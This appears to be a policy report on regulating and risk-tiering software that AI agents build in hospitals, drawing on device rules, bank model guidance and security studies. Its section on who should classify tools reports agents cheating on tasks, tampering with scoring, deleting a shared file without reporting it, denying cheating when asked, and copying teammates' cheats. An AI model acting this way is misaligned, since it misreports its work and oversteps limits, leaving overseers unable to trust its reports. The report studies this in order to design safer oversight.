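American law has no equivalent of Article 5(5). Software that meets the four criteria for decision support is not a device, whoever built it. The position of hospital-built software that fails them is unclear. FDA rules excuse licensed practitioners from registering if they make devices solely for use in their own practice, and give physicians, dentists and optometrists as examples. This exemption easily covers a dentist who adapts an instrument, but it is much less obvious that it covers a health system that runs its own model on every patient in six hospitals.

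UC San Diego's *Response to the White House Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* says a series of non-binding FDA documents has caused confusion about which AI tools are medical devices. It reports that health systems hesitate to adopt a tool without FDA approval when they can't tell whether the tool needs it. The boards that oversee research on patients have borrowed FDA standards for lack of any others. As a result, a researcher's model may get more scrutiny than a model that does the same job but comes from a supplier of electronic records.

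Pathology laboratories have for decades developed their own "homebrew" tests, validated them locally and run them under a pathologist's responsibility. *The case for homebrew AI in diagnostic pathology* (2025) argues for treating AI models the same way, since many useful ones would never earn enough to justify the cost of authorisation. It also warns that a new FDA rule could in effect regulate such models out of existence. A federal court in Texas struck that rule down in March 2025, and the FDA withdrew it later that year. The ruling does not settle the status of a dose calculator, because a dose calculator is not a laboratory test.

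In a 2026 opinion piece in JAMA Health Forum, former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb asked Congress to write a separate framework for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* summarises his argument that the law should neither treat these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated. All three experts RAPS interviewed supported the plan.

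There is a good case for a middle course. Many of the duties on device makers concern selling to outside customers, while a medical centre can monitor its own model, measure the results in its own patients and switch it off the same day. But UC San Diego's complaint counts against any framework that depends on who built the model. If two models do the same thing to the same patients, separate rules for one of them preserve the inconsistency the university objects to. Limiting the framework to academic centres would also leave out small community hospitals, where a nurse can now use an agent to build what once took a research group.

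Gottlieb has commercial interests in the field too. In 2025, when he was urging the FDA to exempt more decision support from review, the news site Healthcare Dive listed him as a partner in a venture capital firm and a board member of Tempus AI. The new proposal would at least add some duties for models that now have no clear ones. UC Health's *Better care at lower cost through patient-centered artificial intelligence regulatory sandboxes* (2026) asks the government for a different solution, in which hospitals would test clinical AI in controlled environments.

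### How many hospitals test their models

Any framework that relies on hospitals to check their own tools assumes that they do. Nong and colleagues (Health Affairs, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 American hospitals and found that about 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had tested them for bias. A federal survey a year later gave higher figures, roughly four in five for accuracy and three in four for bias.

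The rise is encouraging, but the hospitals self-reported, and a hospital can answer yes without having tested every model it uses. The questions were also about predictive models, so we can learn little from the answers about small calculators and scripts.

Nong's team found that hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test them. This may be because a hospital with data scientists who can build a model also has people who can evaluate one. With AI agents, someone with no training in evaluation can now build a working tool, so tools built in-house may not continue to get more testing than bought ones.

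Professional advice has moved towards local testing. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) calls for tests on local data and regular audits for bias. It is a JAMA commentary on recommendations from the Coalition for Health AI and the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals. In an interview with Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, one researcher called local validation "nonnegotiable", citing Epic's sepsis model. The researcher also wants hospitals to govern how they retire tools as well as how they acquire them.

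### How banks rank their models

Banks depend on thousands of calculations that their own staff wrote, from spreadsheets to models that predict which borrowers will default. In 2011 US supervisors issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on how banks should control such models. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with a shorter document, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists other guidance they rescinded at the same time, including a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring.

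Under the new guidance, a bank assesses how much each model matters, called its materiality, from the model's exposure and purpose. Exposure is how far the bank's decisions depend on the model's output, which the bank can measure, for instance, by the size of the portfolio the model affects. Purpose is what the model is for, and models that help the bank meet regulations or manage its financial risks rank higher. The bank then considers materiality together with the model's inherent risk, which rises with its complexity, the number of assumptions and any weaknesses in its data.

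This fills two gaps in IMDRF's grid. Exposure accounts for scale, so a model that affects ten times as many loans can rank higher even if each decision is the same. Inherent risk accounts for how likely the model is to be wrong, which has almost no effect on IMDRF's category. However, a bank has to examine how the model works before ranking it, whereas a maker can apply IMDRF's grid using only a description.

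A bank may only need to identify a model of low materiality, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it important. More material models get more rigorous testing and validation. The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with enough expertise to find faults, independence to report them and standing to get them fixed. On the ward, a pharmacist who could suspend the calculator would meet that description, but a junior colleague of the nurse might not.

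Banks normally validate a model before they first use it. If the business need is urgent, a bank can use the model earlier, provided it tells the people affected about the limitations and considers controls such as limits on use. A hospital could similarly let staff use a new calculator only for adults, and have them repeat each calculation by hand, until the pharmacist has reviewed it.

The Federal Reserve defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories, and excludes "simple arithmetic calculations, such as those found within spreadsheets". It also excludes rule-based software with no such theory behind it. Only tools that already count as models are ranked by materiality, so a spreadsheet that adds up a bank's exposure to one borrower is excluded however much money depends on it, and the nurse's calculator would be too.

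Many banks cover this gap with separate policies for end-user computing, meaning the spreadsheets and small databases that staff build without the IT department. Typically, staff register a spreadsheet if an error could affect the accounts, a payment or a report to a supervisor. The bank then ranks it by the size of the possible error and the complexity of the formulas. For high-ranking spreadsheets, the bank restricts access, records changes and has a second person check them. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority asks banks to consider extending their model controls to rule-based methods that are complex and have a material effect on decisions. This approach is closer to what a hospital needs, although a simple formula can also be dangerous.

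The American guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which it describes as novel and rapidly evolving, and leaves banks to decide how to control them. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that the agencies plan to request information on these systems. The exclusion seems to cover only models that are themselves generative or agentic, so the guidance should still apply to an ordinary statistical model that an agent writes to predict defaults.

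The guidance is not compulsory. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

### JPMorgan's spreadsheets

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives that its Chief Investment Office had traded in London. The bank's own investigation, published in January 2013, described a home-made tool that made the trades look safer than they were.

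The office measured its risk using "value at risk", an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. Traders thought the existing model overstated the figure, so an employee in London who had never built such a model before developed a new one. It ran on a series of Excel spreadsheets, and staff copied figures from one to the next by hand. After the bank adopted it in January 2012, the office's reported risk fell by about half.

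To measure how much a rate had changed, one formula in the spreadsheet was supposed to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. Because the sum of two numbers is twice their average, every such change appeared half as large as it was. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, for example, the spreadsheet divided 10 by 210 and got about 4.8%, when it should have divided 10 by 105 and got about 9.5%. The investigation concluded that this error probably lowered the reported risk.

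The losses came from the trades, not the mistake, and some of the fall in reported risk was intended. But the lower figure brought the office back within its risk limits while the traders were adding to their positions. In May the bank returned to the old model and corrected the figures it had given investors.

The bank's model review group had examined the tool, noticed that staff were moving data by hand and asked for the process to be automated. The group approved the model anyway, and staff were still copying and pasting months later. SR 11-7 had been in force for nine months when the bank adopted the model. The new guidance would also cover the model because the model applies a statistical theory, although the faulty step was simple arithmetic of a kind the definition excludes when it stands alone.

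Within months, a whole trading office was using a spreadsheet built by one employee to measure its risk, and the checks on the spreadsheet had not increased at the same rate. Reviewers had found a weakness in it, but nobody made sure the office fixed it.

### What happens when a tool spreads

| Setting | What counts as spreading | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| EU hospitals | The device passes to another legal entity | The exemption no longer covers it |
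| US hospitals | No general rule for home-made software | Unclear, unless the hospital starts selling the tool |
| US banks | Staff use a model beyond its original purpose, or more business comes to depend on it | The bank considers fresh analysis and tighter controls |

The bank approach fits the ward best. Under it, the first dose for a child would prompt a new review of the calculator, because the nurse built it for adults. A rise from one user to forty would also prompt a review, because more decisions would depend on the calculator. The Federal Reserve also warns that a sound model can carry high risk if people misapply it, as they would by using an adult dose calculator on a children's ward.

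The EU's boundary is easier to enforce because a hospital always knows when it has deliberately given a device to another legal entity, whereas a change of use can go unnoticed. Banks employ staff to look for such changes, but hospital wards do not. A hospital could use both triggers, with a fixed rule for copies that leave the organisation and a more flexible one for new patients, users or purposes inside it.

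Tools can also be riskier as a group than individually. The Federal Reserve advises banks to assess models in aggregate, because several may share an assumption or a data source and fail at once. If an agent copies the same wrong drug concentration into calculators for five wards, a reviewer who sees them one at a time may judge each to be a minor tool, even though the error affects all five wards.

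### Three cheap measures

The EU's rules and the bank guidance differ, but both make an organisation keep track of the tools it has built, assign responsibility for them and look at them again when their use widens. A hospital can do all three without spending forty hours on validation.

The first step is an inventory of tools, because nobody can suspend or correct a calculator they don't know exists. Each entry needs only the tool's purpose, users, location and date of last change. The agent that builds the tool could draft the entry, and the nurse could correct it in two minutes. At that rate, a thousand tools would take about 33 hours of staff time. The inventory should include tools that need no review, since these are the most likely to become important without anyone noticing.

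Each tool also needs a named person as its owner, because the agent will not be running when the pharmacy changes its supplier and the drug arrives at a new strength. The owner corrects the calculator, answers questions about it and makes sure staff carry out whatever a reviewer asked for, which is the step that failed at JPMorgan. If the owner leaves and nobody takes over, the hospital should switch the tool off.

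The third measure is a trigger on wider use, which works better if it doesn't depend on the owner's memory. The calculator could require each new user to enter their ward, and alert the owner if that ward is not in the inventory. If anyone had opened the link elsewhere in the hospital, the nurse would have been alerted that day. This alert would have missed the children on the nurse's own ward, so the calculator should also alert the owner when someone enters a weight too low for an adult, and show no dose until a pharmacist has checked the calculator for use with children.

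## Writing criteria for tools built by AI agents

With an inventory and alerts on wider use, a hospital can find out which tools it has and when one spreads, but it still has to decide how closely to examine each one. Device regulators and banks supply most of the criteria, but IMDRF's grid and the bank guidance rank a tool the same way whoever wrote it. So the first question is whether it should matter that an AI agent wrote the tool.

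### Whether authorship should count

One argument for looking only at how a tool is used is that tools built by people can also do serious harm. Ten times the right dose harms a child just as badly if a pharmacist wrote the formula, and a person built the spreadsheet that misled JPMorgan. Authorship is also hard to establish. Stein could find AI help only where an agent had left traces, and if a hospital treated agent-built tools more strictly, staff would have a reason to delete those traces.

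The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, took roughly this position after months of debate. They argued that AI is just another tool and that people who submit bad code won't read a policy about it, so the project should hold human developers accountable instead of policing their tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux lays down the law on AI generated code*. Other projects disagree. Gentoo banned AI-generated contributions in 2024, citing copyright, quality and ethics, and NetBSD accepts them only with written approval from its core developers, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*.

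The Linux kernel's rule on AI-generated code is stricter than "just another tool" suggests. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* bars AI agents from signing off contributions. A human must review all the AI-generated code, sign it off and take full responsibility for it, and should add a line naming the AI tool. It's FOSS (2026) adds that the maintainers agreed in 2025 that purely machine-generated submissions were not welcome. Linux can treat AI as a tool because someone competent has read the code before it is merged.

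Nobody has read the code in the nurse's calculator, and the nurse couldn't judge it anyway. This is the best reason for treating agent-built tools differently, because when a person writes a script, at least one person once understood how it worked, even if they misunderstood the problem. People can also build many more tools with agents, since a calculator that once took weeks of learning to program now takes fifteen minutes, but the hospital has no more reviewers than before. An agent may also repeat the same mistake in the calculators it builds for every ward that asks.

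### Faults in agent-written applications

The most detailed evidence on how often agent-built tools are faulty concerns security. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, collected 9,041 open-source applications made with Claude Code or Lovable. They included an application only if an agent had started it and written at least 90% of its code. They then drew 200 at random from the web applications that were online. AI agents searched the code for faults, and two of the researchers confirmed each one by hand.

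Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one fault that an attacker could exploit, and those 182 had a median of six such faults. About two-thirds of the 1,186 faults were of high or critical severity. Access controls were broken in 64% of the applications. One healthcare platform exposed a large amount of customer information. In another application, the login never checked the password because the agent had left a note to add that step later and nobody added it.

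More than half of the faults occurred because the agent did not apply security rules that the user had left unstated, such as checking permissions on the server. A nurse who asks an agent to build a calculator won't state these rules either.

The 15 small applications, with up to 5,000 lines of code, were not much safer than the larger ones. They had about two faults each, and more faults per line. Deng and colleagues left out applications under 500 lines, so a simple dose calculator may be smaller than anything they tested.

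They also had no comparison group of applications written by people, so the 91% isn't evidence that agents do worse. *VibeGuard* (2026) cites a CodeRabbit figure of 1.7 times as many problems in AI-generated code as in code written by people, but CodeRabbit sells automated code review. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), a benchmark, found exploitable flaws in more than 70% of the agent-written code that otherwise worked correctly. That result is a year old, but the 2026 audit gives little reason to think the problem has gone away.

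On a closed hospital network, a wrong formula is a bigger danger than an intruder. There is little evidence about this danger, because neither study measured how often agent-built tools give wrong answers. The ToolMaker tests are more relevant to it, and 3 of ToolMaker's 15 tools failed them.

Deng and colleagues also tested what reduces faults. They chose 70 of the vulnerabilities, restored each project to its state before the fault appeared, and asked an agent to build the same feature again. They tried eight set-ups three times each on every vulnerability, for a total of 1,680 runs.

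| Change to the set-up | Runs in which the fault came back |
|---|---|
| None (short request, mid-range model) | 25.7% |
| Request adds that the code should be ready for production | 11.0% |
| Agent has a set of security instructions | 11.9% |
| Request asks the agent to review its own changes | 23.8% |
| Stronger model | 26.2% |
| Weaker model | 39.5% |
| Detailed request with technical instructions | 45.7% |

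A few extra words in the request cut the rate by more than half, so a hospital could easily make its agents add them every time. Asking the agent to check its own work barely helped. In about a fifth of the runs where the fault came back, the agent had recognised the risk but delivered the insecure code anyway, often with a warning or a comment instead of a fix.

In 22% of the combinations of fault and set-up, the same request to the same agent produced the fault in some runs but not in others. A pharmacist who approves a calculator has therefore approved only that piece of code. If the agent rewrites the calculator, even from the same request, the approval does not cover the new version.

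### Faults in shared skills

Studies of skills, the reusable instruction folders that agents load, report very different rates of security problems because they count different things. *Agent Skills in the Wild* found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of 31,132 skills. It counted malicious code, careless code and patterns that could be dangerous even without malicious intent, and its scanner could not reliably tell these apart. The scanner flagged 67.4% of security-testing skills, partly because their legitimate work resembles an attack. Skills that included scripts had about twice the odds of a vulnerability as instruction-only skills.

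*Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared the results of marketplaces' own scanners across 238,180 skills. One marketplace labelled 46.8% of its skills as suspicious, another 23% and a third 6%. The study then checked whether 2,887 flagged skills made sense as part of the software projects they came from. Only 15 of these, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious, which suggests that most of the alarms were false.

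Confirmed attacks are even rarer. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a study that examined 98,380 skills and confirmed from their behaviour that 157 were malicious, or about one in 600. These rates can't be used to compare agents with people, because the collections mix skills from both. They do show that a scanner that checks code without accounting for its purpose will produce mostly false alarms, so a hospital that based its tiers on one would waste most of its reviewers' time.

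The evidence for repetition is better. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (2026) compared 137,470 skills and found that 66.8% had at least one near-copy, nearly always by a different author. Starting from 938 skills with code relevant to security, it traced 6,376 related skills by 2,301 authors. Related skills don't all share the same faults, but finding a fault in one would be a good reason to check the others.

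AI authorship should therefore not raise a tool's tier by itself. Nearly every new tool on a ward will soon have had help from an agent, so a rule that moved them all up would not distinguish between them. A reviewer needs to know whether a competent person has read the code and where else the same code runs. Both questions apply equally to a spreadsheet typed by hand. If nobody has read the code, the reviewer should test the tool and give no weight to the builder's account of how it works. If there are copies, the hospital should assign them all to the same tier, based on the most dangerous use of any of them.

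### What to take from device rules, and what to add

Two factors carry over from medical devices to tools built by AI agents. The first is whether the tool informs a person, directs the next step or acts by itself. The second is the harm a wrong output could do, as in the FDA's 2026 discussion paper.

The severity of a harm also depends on whether anyone can undo it. The website Reward Hacking in the Wild has collected 3,607 public complaints about AI agents misbehaving and had a language model rate the damage. Its *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* classifies 79% as causing no real damage or a recoverable loss, 17% as causing damage that was hard to recover from, and 3.4% as causing irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the complaints, and they concern what agents did, not the tools they built. The scale is still useful because a builder can usually tell whether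 a mistake would be reversible and can often change the tool to make it so.

The record of missed harm adds five things that the device grid leaves out or barely counts:

- **Reach:** how many people and programs rely on the tool.
- **Permissions:** whether the tool can move money, use passwords, change records or control machines.
- **Time:** whether anyone can check the output before it takes effect.
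- **Expertise:** whether the user would know a wrong answer.
- **Visibility:** how cheaply someone can see an error. A misspelt name is obvious on the page, while a wrong potassium level is not.

Several of these appear in N81, the 2025 document in which IMDRF asks makers to describe the user's training, how far the logic can be explained, how late in a patient's care the output arrives and how independently the software operates. N81 does not weight them. Permissions matter more for agent-built tools than for most medical software, because an agent often has access to a person's files and accounts, and the script it writes may too. Holzbauer and colleagues found 12 working passwords and keys that authors had left in published skills.

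Published schemes for agent-built software cover parts of this. The three tiers that Ong and colleagues propose for clinicians do not cover money or machines. *VibeGuard* proposes a security gate for AI-generated code in response to faults in the software itself, including a leak of Claude Code that came from how the company packaged the application for release, not from an error in its code. A dose calculator could be secure and still use the wrong formula, which is a different problem.

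### A draft grid

The following draft is an untested proposal. Its two factors and most of its pattern come from IMDRF, its treatment of harm follows the FDA's discussion paper, and its attention to reach follows the American bank guidance. The definitions of harm, the triggers and the way they combine are new.

| Worst credible harm | Informs | Directs the next step | Acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, or undone within minutes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
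| Costly, but people can put it right | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Death, lasting injury or a large loss that nobody can reverse | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Tier 4 needs the closest examination. The tier numbers match IMDRF's categories except in the top right cell, where a tool that acts stays in tier 1 if its worst mistake is trivial or easy to reverse. With IMDRF's number in that cell, every script that moves a file would start in tier 2.

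"Credible" means something that could happen in ordinary use, including when a tired person types the wrong number. The builder should add up the harm across everyone who uses the tool. If a mistake wastes five minutes for each of 500 people, the total is about 42 hours, which is no longer small. Harm counts as reversible only if somebody would notice it in time to reverse it.

Four triggers then adjust the result.

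| Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|
| The tool can move money, use credentials that open other people's accounts or records, change shared records that people rely on, or control a machine | At least tier 3 |
| People outside the organisation can reach the tool, and it stores personal data | At least tier 3 |
| People outside the builder's team use it, or another program or agent acts on its output | One tier higher |
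| Users lack the time, skill or separate information to notice a wrong result | One tier higher |

The last two triggers don't apply to tools in the top row of the grid, and no tool goes above tier 4. The first two triggers set a minimum because a tool with these powers can do harm unrelated to its purpose. For example, a script that only reads holiday dates from the staff system, but logs in with an administrator's password, can delete the whole system if it has a bug.

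Only the last trigger depends on whether there is a human check, and the lack of one can raise a tool's tier. A check should lower the tier only after someone has measured how many errors it catches.

Staff will disagree about what some of these words mean, as IMDRF's examples suggest. Before adopting the draft, a hospital should have several people who didn't write it classify the same twenty tools independently. The definition needs revising wherever their answers differ.

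### Five tools

| Tool | Output | Worst credible harm | Grid | Triggers | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File renamer, used on the builder's own folder | Acts | Small, with a record of the old names | 1 | None | 1 |
| Ward dose calculator | Directs | A patient's death | 3 | None on one ward, if it shows its working | 3 |
| Payroll script that sends payments | Acts | Costly, but people can put it right | 3 | Moves money | 3 |
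| Program driving a laboratory robot, with patients' samples | Acts | A wrong diagnosis, or the loss of a sample nobody can replace | 4 | Controls a machine | 4 |
| Filter choosing which patient alerts a nurse sees | Acts | A patient's death | 4 | Users can't notice errors | 4 |

**The file renamer** can destroy data if it gives two files the same name and the second overwrites the first. It belongs in tier 1 only if it never overwrites a file and saves a list of the old names. An agent can add both safeguards in a minute. If someone uses it on the shared folder where the radiology department keeps its scans, it moves to at least tier 3, because doctors rely on those names to find the right patient.

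**The dose calculator** is in tier 3 from the start, whereas on IMDRF's grid it reached category III only when colleagues used it for children. The draft doesn't distinguish between adults and children here because a large enough overdose can kill either. The calculator moves to tier 4 if a second ward starts using it, if another agent copies its answers into treatment plans, or if it shows only a final dose that a hurried nurse has no way to check.

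A change of design can legitimately lower a tool's tier. If the payroll script sends payments, it is in tier 3 both because it acts and because it moves money. If the agent removes the script's access to the bank and has it prepare a file for a payroll officer to approve, the script directs the next step instead, and it falls in tier 2 of the grid. The lower tier is justified only if the officer can check the file against separate information, such as last month's pay and the hours each person worked. Comparing only the totals would catch a misplaced decimal point in everyone's pay, but would probably miss one in a single cleaner's pay, and the cleaner may then be unable to pay the rent.

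**The laboratory robot** moves small amounts of liquid between rows of tiny wells. If the program is off by one well, each patient gets the result from a neighbouring well. No alarm sounds, and the numbers look normal. Some samples, such as biopsies, may be impossible to take again. The same program used with coloured water in a training room could do little harm, but it would stay in tier 3 because the arm can still hit someone. A reviewer could first test the program with a different colour of water in each well and check where each colour ends up.

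**The alert filter** is the easiest of the five to classify too low. It gives no advice and changes no record, so a builder could sincerely say that it only informs. That is true when it shows an alert, but when it hides one, nobody will respond, and no person takes part in that decision. IMDRF describes almost the same case, software that filters out normal findings by itself and sends abnormal ones to a clinician, and calls it "conditionally autonomous". The nurse can't notice the error either, because a hidden alert looks the same as no alert.

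A filter that sorts the alerts but hides none would direct the nurse's attention without acting, so it would fall in tier 3 of the grid. It would stay there only if nurses had time to read the whole list. A filter that hides newsletters from the same nurse belongs in tier 1. The two filters could have identical code, so a reviewer who looked only at the code couldn't tell them apart.

### Who should place the tool

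The building agent is the obvious candidate to apply the grid because it has just written the code, is already running, and can do it in seconds. But it is also trying to finish a task, and a high tier would delay that.

Agents differ greatly in how they behave when a shortcut is available. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which uses 25 scenarios to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. One agent that had to free disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

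| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The error ranges are wide. For Claude Opus 5.5, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences near the top of the table mean little. Faisal notes that Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers. None of the scenarios involves placing a tool in a tier, so a rate of 0.8% doesn't mean that the agent would misplace 0.8% of tools. It could misplace more through honest misunderstanding, as people do.

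Even so, the highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, and a hospital often won't know which model its staff used. Someone worried about patient data may well choose an open-weight model because it can run on the hospital's own computers. A rule that relied on the building agent would be reasonable with some models but reckless with others.

Asking an agent afterwards whether it cheated is not much of a safeguard. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated without being prompted to. Most would not admit it when asked, according to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The institute used another language model to detect the cheating, and warns that this monitor may have missed some cases.

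A second model could classify the tool instead. It isn't trying to finish the task the tool was built for, and models are good at finding faults in code. Deng and colleagues' AI auditors found 95.7% of the known vulnerabilities in a practice application. In the main study, a separate validation agent passed 1,287 suspected faults to the researchers, who agreed with 92% of them. The audit took about 39 minutes of computing time per application, which is reasonable for a payroll script but excessive for a file renamer.

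A second model usually lacks context. The marketplace scanners raised so many false alarms because they looked at skills in isolation, and a model could not learn from reading a tool that the ward has started admitting children. Agents may also ignore the second model's rejections. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' work. After an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of the agents who saw it cheated anyway. When the record showed an accepted cheat, 94% did. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

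These were tests of cheating on tasks, and nobody has repeated them with tiers. But if an agent learns from shared notes that calling a tool "reference only" got it into tier 1, others might copy the wording. The second model should work from the code and the builder's answers, and the hospital should keep its past rulings out of the notes that building agents read. Using a model from another developer would also help, because two copies of the same model may miss the same things.

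The user has information that neither model has: who the patients are, how rushed the shift is and what people do with the answer. But the user has usually also built the tool, doesn't want an afternoon's work rejected and can't read the code. A central reviewer, such as a pharmacist or someone in the IT department, has neither weakness and is the only one likely to notice that five wards have the same wrong concentration. There are too few central reviewers to classify every tool, though, and central vetting can also fail. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) describes an attack that put 1,184 malicious skills into one marketplace even though it had official vetting tools. Vetting can miss harmful skills that look harmless until they run.

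Classifying a tool is probably best split among the building agent, the user, a second model and the central reviewer, according to what each can do. The building agent lists facts that others can check against the code, such as what the tool can write to and which passwords it uses. The user states who will rely on the tool and the worst thing a wrong answer could cause. The second model checks the agent's list and uses both sets of answers to place the tool in a tier, without seeing the builder's preferred tier. If the user or the building agent gives a higher tier, that tier stands. The central reviewer settles disputes, confirms every placement in tiers 3 and 4, and is the only one who may lower a tier.

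This arrangement depends on the user being honest about how they use the tool. A second model can't detect a false answer that fits the code, so someone has to check the logs and visit the ward.

### Whether this would smother useful tools

A nurse might reasonably object that nobody asked permission to use a pocket calculator, and that a grid, four triggers and a second opinion are a lot to get through before a good idea can help a patient. Rogers found that heavy review deters newcomers, which supports this concern because staff who build tools with agents are among the least experienced builders.

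For most small tools, the process would consist of two ratings and four yes-or-no questions, with an agent drafting the answers. Anything whose worst mistake is trivial or easily undone goes into tier 1 unless it has dangerous permissions or exposes personal data. That covers rotas, formatting scripts, meeting notes and the file renamer. A builder can often lower a tool's tier by adding an undo function, showing the working or removing access to a password the tool doesn't need. Rewording the tool's description doesn't change its tier, which is an improvement on a medical device rule that depends on whether software "informs" or "drives".

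The grid would still put some useful tools in too high a tier. A page that converts pounds to kilograms only provides information, but a wrong weight can lead to a fatal dose, so the page starts in tier 2 and moves to tier 3 once other wards use it. That seems excessive for one multiplication. A sensible solution is to review one converter thoroughly and let the whole hospital link to it, so that each ward doesn't need its own review. Many tools probably overlap enough for this to work. In *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills*, 67% of the skills with near-copies had a more complete version elsewhere in the same family.

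The dose calculator would still be delayed. The ward could allow limited use in the meantime, as banks do when the need is urgent, but a nurse who has to repeat every calculation by hand may decide not to use the calculator.

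## Setting the cut-off and checking what falls below it

The draft grid ranks tools, but a hospital still has to decide which of them need a review before anyone uses them. Delaying a tool is worthwhile if the review would prevent more loss than it costs. The hospital should therefore review a tool when

n × p × a × L × d > c

- **n** is the number of times people will run the tool.
- **p** is the share of runs that give a wrong result.
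- **a** is the share of those errors that someone acts on.
- **L** is the average loss from each error that someone acts on.
- **d** is the share of faults that a review would catch.
- **c** is the cost of the review, including the builder's time and the delay.

Like the grid, this rule is an untested proposal.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI agent writes a script that drafts orders for a hospital's stockroom. One order in 100 is wrong. Staff catch most of these, but 30% still go to the supplier, and each costs $500 in returns and rush deliveries. A review would cost $1,000 and catch 60% of the faults. These figures are invented.

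Each run loses an average of $1.50 (1% × 30% × $500), and a review would prevent $0.90 of that. Over 2,000 runs, the $1,000 review would prevent $1,800 of loss, a net saving of $800. If the stockroom needs only 40 orders, the review would prevent just $36 of loss. The break-even point is about 1,111 runs, but it changes considerably with the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Break-even point |
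|---|---|
| None | 1,111 runs |
| The script sends orders without anyone checking them | 333 runs |
| Each error costs $50 | 11,111 runs |
| One order in 1,000 is wrong | 11,111 runs |
| A second AI model does the review for $20 and catches 30% of faults | 44 runs |

A review that takes little effort can be worthwhile for almost any tool in daily use, even if it misses most faults. This is another reason to have several levels of review instead of one large step.

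The share of errors that people act on is easy to underestimate. When the AI was wrong, the doctors in Chanda's study gave up a right answer about 35% of the time, so an estimate of 30% is slightly optimistic. The value of d should also count only faults that somebody fixes, so it should exclude the weakness that JPMorgan's reviewers found in the bank's spreadsheets, which went unfixed.

Builders rarely know how often people will use a new tool. If a tool's mistakes cause only small losses, the hospital can log its runs and review it later. Waiting until the stockroom script has run 200 times would lose the hospital about $180 that an earlier review would have saved. In return, reviewers spend no time on scripts that people abandon after a week. Innolitics argues similarly about medical devices, saying that a study before sale measures one version on one test population, while monitoring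 catches failures that nobody could have predicted. That argument is weaker when the first failure could kill someone.

### Where the rule fails

A new tool has no record of errors, so any value for p is a guess. Testing narrows the range, but less than people tend to expect. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of a simple formula. If n operations pass without a complication, the true complication rate could still be as high as 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 300 operations that limit is 1%, because a procedure that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of going well 300 times in a row.

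The same formula works for test runs if their inputs resemble those in real use. After 100 correct runs, the stockroom script's error rate could still be as high as 3%, which would put the break-even point at 370 runs. After 300 correct runs, the highest plausible rate falls to 1% and the break-even point rises to 1,111 runs. A hospital should use the highest plausible rate, so that builders who test more need fewer reviews.

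Testing can't usefully estimate how often rare catastrophes occur. Suppose the hospital values the loss from a fatal overdose at $10 million, nurses run the dose calculator 2,000 times, and the other figures stay the same. If a fatal error occurs once in a million runs, a review prevents $3,600 of expected loss and is worth its cost, but at once in ten million runs it prevents only $360. Ruling out the higher rate would require about three million correct test runs. The formula also treats a certain loss of $1,000 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 million as equal, although the larger loss could close a small clinic.

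The hospital should therefore apply the rule only to tools whose mistakes people can correct. It should review every tool that could cause death, lasting injury or a large irreversible loss, and every other tool in tiers 3 and 4, no matter how rarely people use it.

The rule also gives the wrong answer if the organisation counts only its own losses. For example, an insurer that uses a tool to project how long patients need care could record a wrongly shortened stay as a saving. L has to include what the patient loses. The builder's department has a reason to leave out the patient's losses, so someone outside the department should set L.

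### How many reviews the hospital can do

A cut-off also has to match the time reviewers have. If staff build 400 tools a week, the cut-off flags 10% of them, and each review takes three hours, the hospital needs 120 reviewer hours a week. That is four people each spending 30 hours a week on reviews.

The next table shows the effect of moving the hospital's cut-off. The number of tools above each cut-off is invented, and every tool is assumed to have the same error rate and losses as the stockroom script.

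| Review tools expected to run more than | Tools flagged each week | Reviewer hours | Loss prevented by reviewing a tool at the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 times | 20 (5%) | 60 | $4,500 |
| 1,111 times | 40 (10%) | 120 | $1,000 |
| 500 times | 80 (20%) | 240 | $450 |
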